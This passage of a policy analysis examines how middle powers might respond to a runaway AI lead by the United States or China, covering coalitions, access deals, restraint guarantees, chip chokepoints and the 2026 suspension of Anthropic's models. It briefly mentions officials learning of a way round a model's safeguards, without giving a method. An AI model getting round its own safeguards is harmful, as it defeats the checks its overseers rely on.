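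Penalties alone would probably not keep members in the coalition at the start. A coalition with 20 percent of world GDP would have a smaller economy than the United States, which has about a quarter. If leaving costs a member 2 percent of its income, the United States can threaten tariffs that cost it 3 percent. A member that gives in can also ask for American help against the coalition's penalties. If India left a coalition that had barely reached the threshold, the remaining members might have about 5 percent of the world's population.

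A shared belief that superintelligence could arrive soon would help more, but middle powers may not hold it. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that they do not appreciate how far and how fast AI is progressing. A government that sees superintelligence as a distant possibility will not accept a trade war to prevent it.

The same reader doubted that trade restrictions would stop a superpower that expected superintelligence within two to five years. The author replied that the restrictions could still slow its programme and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. But most middle powers have no nuclear weapons, and the others have small arsenals that a much stronger leader might eventually find. Economic penalties do give the coalition a response short of a nuclear threat, an option that nuclear-armed middle powers lacked on their own.

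The proposal also depends on a large power, because its last step is for one superpower to join the coalition. Before that, the coalition can delay both superpowers and make dangerous research more expensive. Afterwards, it can put far more pressure on the other superpower, but the new member could dominate the coalition.

### Keeping access instead of confronting the leader

A newsletter essay from Forethought recommends nearly the opposite strategy. It predicts that the United States will develop superintelligence, and advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the US stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to the best AI.

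In the first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. They let American companies build data centres on their territory, invest in those companies and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. They also build factories and robots, because AI can't produce physical goods without them. If the United States refuses access, they threaten to send chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand the ability to disable American data centres if the United States breaks its promise.

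In the second stage, they use this leverage to insist that superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack or subdue them. In the essay's scenario, the United States could still become far richer than everyone else, even producing 99 percent of world GDP, but it could not use that wealth to control them.

This would count as containment if it worked, but the essay is also pessimistic about the second stage. The restriction would be permanent only if the United States could not remove it by retraining the AI, building another one or sending soldiers to the data centre. That would mean giving real political and military power to an AI. Other governments would also find the arrangement hard to verify, a task the essay compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

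In the first stage, the middle powers' threat to switch to China is useful only while China can offer comparable AI and has a chance of winning. If the United States gains a runaway lead, switching becomes less attractive just when middle powers most need the option. By helping the United States, they may bring that moment closer. The essay recognises that their leverage will shrink and urges them to start making demands early.

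The strategy therefore works best when two large powers compete for the support of many smaller ones. Smaller states would also get better terms by negotiating together. If each tries to become the most valued partner, the leader can give access to the ones that ask for least.

### Restraint by the leading state

The leader might choose to limit itself, if only to avoid a preventive war. Patell and Guest describe two ways for the United States to reassure its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy their independence. The first is to ensure that aggression would harm the United States itself, for example by making public promises that would damage its reputation if broken. The second, which they call a "foreclosure guarantee", is to act now to make aggression very difficult or impossible later. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models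 follow.

Promises are the easier option, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if their country gained from it. Other governments can punish a broken promise only if they still have something the United States wants. A large rival whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack can keep that ability for longer than ten small states, which the United States could betray one at a time.

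Patell and Guest reply that restraint does not have to be fully convincing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would gain that advantage if it exists, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to crush the rival. The overall danger is 10 percent. If reassurance lowers the 40 percent to 20 percent, the overall danger falls to 5 percent. A rival that is sure of winning a preventive war, and considers such a war 8 percent as bad as losing its independence, would attack when the danger is 10 percent but not when it is 5 percent.

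Reassuring ten rivals would be harder, because the leader has to satisfy the most fearful of those able to attack. An American promise that satisfies China might not satisfy Russia, which has less AI of its own and so less chance of catching up. A promise of restraint also gives governments that believe it less reason to join a coalition, and if the leader's intentions change after it has pulled ahead, they may have nothing ready to stop it.

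## How states respond to the concentration of AI in two countries

In 2026 most governments were trying to secure access to American or Chinese AI, and hardly any were preparing to stop either country from pulling ahead. Their behaviour is the most direct evidence of how states react to a lead in AI, although nobody yet knows whether this will become a runaway lead.

### Who holds what

Five American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the five largest American spenders were on course to put more than $700 billion into data centres and other capital projects in 2026. It also reports that private investment in AI reached almost $286 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China. The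 Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs.

The gap between the United States and China is smaller in models produced than in private investment. The United States produced 59 of the notable models on one list of 2025 releases, China 35 and South Korea eight. China produced more than half as many as the United States with about 4 percent as much private investment. But a notable model is not necessarily a frontier one, and the most capable models are American. China also installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which could matter if the country leading in AI had to use that lead to produce large numbers of weapons.

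Countries without frontier companies can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Leicht wrote in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, an essay from mid-2025, that the best of these were roughly half a year behind the frontier. In December 2026 the best were Chinese and still some months behind. If the leader's strength doubled every six months, a half-year lag would leave a country half as strong as the leader.

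American companies design the leading AI chips, but neither superpower makes most of them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines from the Netherlands, materials from Japan and memory from South Korea.

Measured by computing power, the United States has passed both of Fiammenghi's thresholds, one third and about 45 percent, yet it has not provoked a broad coalition against it. Other governments apparently do not see privately owned data centres as the threat they once saw in armies.

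### Eighteen days in June

Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version for the public, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but said the method had exposed only minor software flaws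 that other public models could also find. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). It later removed the limits on OpenAI too.

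The damage was limited because the cut-off was short and Anthropic's older models stayed available. But partner countries lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own networks while the American government could still have used it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, a longer cut-off would help the leader attack, since defenders would find flaws more slowly.

Foreign governments do not seem to have forced the reversal. MeriTalk attributes it to Anthropic's agreement to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. The order also hurt the United States itself, because it took Fable away from American customers. That harm would disappear once companies could verify customers' nationality, which would make it easier to cut off only foreigners.

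### What governments did next

China's response looks most like balancing. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members including Pakistan and Russia. Kyle Chan of Brookings explains in ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. China is also building its own models and chips. Its response fits the inference from Levy and Thompson's work on sea powers that the second-largest AI power would resist first. But China would probably want a strong AI industry even if no country were ahead of it, so not all of its investment is a reaction to the American lead.

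Some middle powers have taken small steps towards balancing together. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for countries with enough in common to form coalitions issue by issue. Hague (2026) quotes the speech with approval. In *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI, middle powers must find a workaround*, McElroy (2026) saw similar thinking behind Carney's visit to Europe that September. In July, Britain promised to share its methods for testing AI models with other countries' safety institutes. Its technology minister, Liz Kendall, added that this work should not be seen as weakening ties with the United States.

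Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, published in October 2026, found that middle powers increasingly recognised the need to cooperate, and it urged Britain to help. Shared testing could give them better warning of a dangerous model but, unlike the proposed treaty coalitions, would not commit them to act against one.

The United Arab Emirates came closer to bandwagoning. In May 2025 it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build giant data centres. Chatham House warned in February 2026 that such alignment depends on one superpower remaining willing and able to provide access, and four months later the American order showed how quickly that willingness could end. The European Union still joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, in late June, after France had at first opposed joining. Governments may have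 wanted closer ties to the United States because they had seen what losing access was like. But minerals and Chinese pressure also influenced the EU's decision, and neither the EU nor the Emirates treats the United States as an enemy it has decided to obey.

Kazakhstan is hedging by keeping ties with both the United States and China so that it doesn't depend on either. "We don't want this binary choice", a former Kazakh diplomat told the Associated Press. Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the country up to Pax Silica in Washington in June, and to China's organisation in Shanghai, as a founding member, three weeks later. Kazakhstan has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving the American chip company Nvidia, and received a record $2.8 billion of direct investment from China in 2025. It can offer both countries minerals and cheap electricity.

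Washington is trying to make countries choose between its AI coalition, Pax Silica, and rival efforts. The State Department says countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in efforts to advance a competing vision for AI. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter with a broader condition, that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Brookings points out that the draft does not name China, so its wording could cover an independent coalition of middle powers. Qin also tried to keep its opponents from uniting, but it used bribes and false promises, while the United States has so far used membership terms.

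Buck-passing, or leaving others to deal with a threat, is harder to identify because few governments agree that there is a threat. The closest example is the EU's plan for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres that would give Europe more of its own computing power. In February 2025 the EU hoped to raise €20 billion for them. The tender it opened on 30 July 2026 offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from member states, and relied on private investors for the rest. Member states were still arguing about who would pay and where the computers would go, which is consistent with Olson and Zeckhauser's theory that allies tend to contribute too little to goods they share.

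| Response | Example | Date | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | China founds a rival AI organisation | July 2026 | China would want its own AI industry anyway |
| Bandwagoning | The Emirates join Stargate | May 2025 | They do not see the United States as a threat |
| Buck-passing | EU members argue over who pays for data centres | July 2026 | They may simply disagree about the value |
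| Hedging | Kazakhstan joins both blocs | June and July 2026 | Washington may soon make it choose |

### Who could withhold chips

When several countries sell the same part, any one of them can defeat a supply ban by continuing to sell. But the main chip suppliers mostly sell different parts, and a leader needs nearly all of them, so one supplier might be enough to cut off the leader's chip production. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each had an independent 20 percent chance of cutting off the leader, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 59 percent. This favours having many powers, but it brings back the volunteer's dilemma, because the country that acts would face the leader's retaliation while the others kept selling.

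The timings in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has tried a complete ban on a leading AI state.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When the leader would feel it | What would hold the supplier back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Finished advanced chips | Within weeks or months | It needs American help against China |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Within months | It relies on American troops, and an American company makes some of this memory |
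| Japan | Wafers, chemicals and production equipment | Within months, as stocks run out | It relies on the American alliance |
| Netherlands | Machines that print the finest circuits, and their maintenance | Years for new machines, sooner for repairs | The machines contain American technology |

The Netherlands would have less leverage in a crisis than ASML's monopoly suggests. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip, but it sells them to chipmakers, not AI companies. To hurt an American AI leader, the Netherlands would have to stop supplying or servicing factories in Taiwan and South Korea as well, and those countries would be among the first to suffer.

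How long an export ban would work depends on how hard the product is to replace. In July 2019 Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chipmaking. Korean companies found other sources and kept their factories running, so the restrictions lost most of their force within months, and Japan removed them in 2023. Also in 2019, the Dutch government held back a licence to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to China after American pressure. China has since made its chips mainly with older equipment while trying to develop its own replacement, so the ban still mattered years later.

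Even a perfect ban on new chips leaves the leader with the chips it already has. Suppose its stock of chips normally doubles every year and its software becomes four times as efficient each year, the rate in Sytsma's calculation before any further speed-up. Its AI would then become eight times as strong in a year, doubling every four months. Without new chips, it would still become four times as strong, doubling every six months. The ban would slow the leader more if researchers needed more chips to keep improving the software, and less if the leader moved chips from its customers to its researchers.

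All four suppliers depend on the United States for some of their defence, and they have used their positions against China at American urging. Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, after the United States imposed its own controls. Much of a supply ban would already be in place if China had the runaway lead, but containing an American lead would require the suppliers to cut off a country that helps defend them. Brookings expects that even a modest independent coalition could face American threats over chip licences, cloud contracts and security ties. It advises middle powers against using their supply positions as leverage, because that would invite confrontation.

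China has been less cautious. In April 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and that October it announced wider limits. The United States eased some of its own measures in the truce that followed. This was a trade dispute, so it is weak evidence of how either country would behave if its survival were at stake. But China did use a chokepoint against the United States and win concessions, which the smaller powers with comparable chokepoints have not attempted.

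### Four worlds for middle powers

Whether small powers can do without the leader's AI depends on how much better the leading models are than free or cheap ones, a gap Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium". They describe four possible worlds based on the size of this premium and the speed of progress at the frontier.

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
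| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, the scenario closest to a runaway lead, one company or a few build AI that others cannot easily copy. Large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, and the companies learn to block distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips through export controls, so the gap with China widens quickly. The United States then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems for itself and a few trusted partners.

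When the premium is small, as in Transform or Die, AI may improve just as fast, but other countries can get nearly the same thing cheaply. No state would then have much of a lead to contain, and the important difference between countries would be how quickly they put AI to use. Many small powers could cope fairly well. In Chokepoint World, cheap alternatives would be of little use, and only a state able to build at the frontier could keep up. Fast progress and a large premium may also go together, because progress that depends on huge amounts of computing power is both fast and hard to copy.

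Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding a position in the supply chain that others depend on. They consider such a position valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones, but it takes a long time to build. Taiwan's strength in chips goes back to investments in the early 1980s. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of chip packaging and testing services from one percent to eight percent in ten years, according to Bennett School (2026). A country without such a position is unlikely to acquire one in time to matter against a leader that doubles its strength every six months.

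### Whether to pool

Brookings argues that middle powers should pool the work and facilities that need scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, and let each country control how it uses the results. It proposes starting with factories, power grids, hospitals and similar systems, where American companies are less entrenched and a buyer might reject a Chinese product on security grounds, however low its price. Europe would contribute money and a large market, Japan robotics and precision engineering, and South Korea memory chips and capable models.

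The effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Brookings proposes using public procurement to help close the gap. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, 200 times the public money in the gigafactory tender. If they committed one percent of that in advance, companies could borrow against €20 billion a year in guaranteed sales. This would still be small compared with American spending, but much of the money is already in public budgets.

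Brookings also proposes giving members access in proportion to what they contribute, and making major decisions by supermajority so that no single country can block them. These rules address two of the problems in models of joint action, since they reward contributions and avoid waiting for the slowest member. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and firm orders for aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for a product.

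A more basic problem, according to Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, is that every strategy open to middle powers requires access to computing power, model weights and advanced AI services, none of which they control. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings would build on, has 44 corporate investors and valuable data from Japanese factories, but its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which the United States could restrict.

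In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) conclude that middle powers should focus on adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments, because that is a race they can win. But Leicht has also argued that allied democracies should build frontier models together, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That annual cost is less than a fifth of what five American companies were spending in 2026.

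In *The trouble with the middle powers project*, a November 2026 column in The Straits Times, Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Countries would find it hard to build an AI coalition against a state that also supplies their defence.

The timetable supports doubts about pooling. The EU's first gigafactories should open around mid-2028, about 18 months from now, and a leader doubling its strength every six months would be eight times as strong by then. Pooling still looks worthwhile if progress is slower or if open models stay close to the frontier. But Brookings wants pooling to preserve choice and bargaining power, a less ambitious goal than containment, and rules out trying to match the United States or China across the board.

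### A lead that does not yet look like a threat to survival

Governments are mostly acting like customers worried about a supplier, seeking guaranteed access to AI, an alternative supplier and a say in the rules. Kazakhstan can join both blocs because it does not expect either to destroy it, and Europe can spend months arguing over data centres because delay looks expensive but does not seem to threaten its survival. The great powers in Levy and Thompson's studies treated the leading sea power in much the same way.

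Events in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how the same governments would respond to a leader they feared. Britain's defence spending rose steeply between 1934 and 1940, and a visible danger might change AI policy just as much. The year does give some evidence about the period before the danger is visible, which is when a coalition would have to form if the leader grew quickly. In 2026 the second-largest power was already competing in earnest, while the middle powers held meetings and signed agreements that committed them to very little.

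States also continued to look to the two largest powers to solve the problem. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) proposes that Britain use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek global protection against losing control of AI, but says this needs the support of both the United States and China. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November but, according to Rachman, agreed on nothing significant.

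Chatham House (2026) concluded in March that the economics and politics of AI made international coordination "close to impossible" for the time being. It advised governments to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to cooperate afterwards. This plan could work if the crisis were a large cyberattack by criminals, which would frighten everyone but leave governments able to act. Cooperation would come too late if the first unmistakable crisis were a leading state using a decisive advantage.
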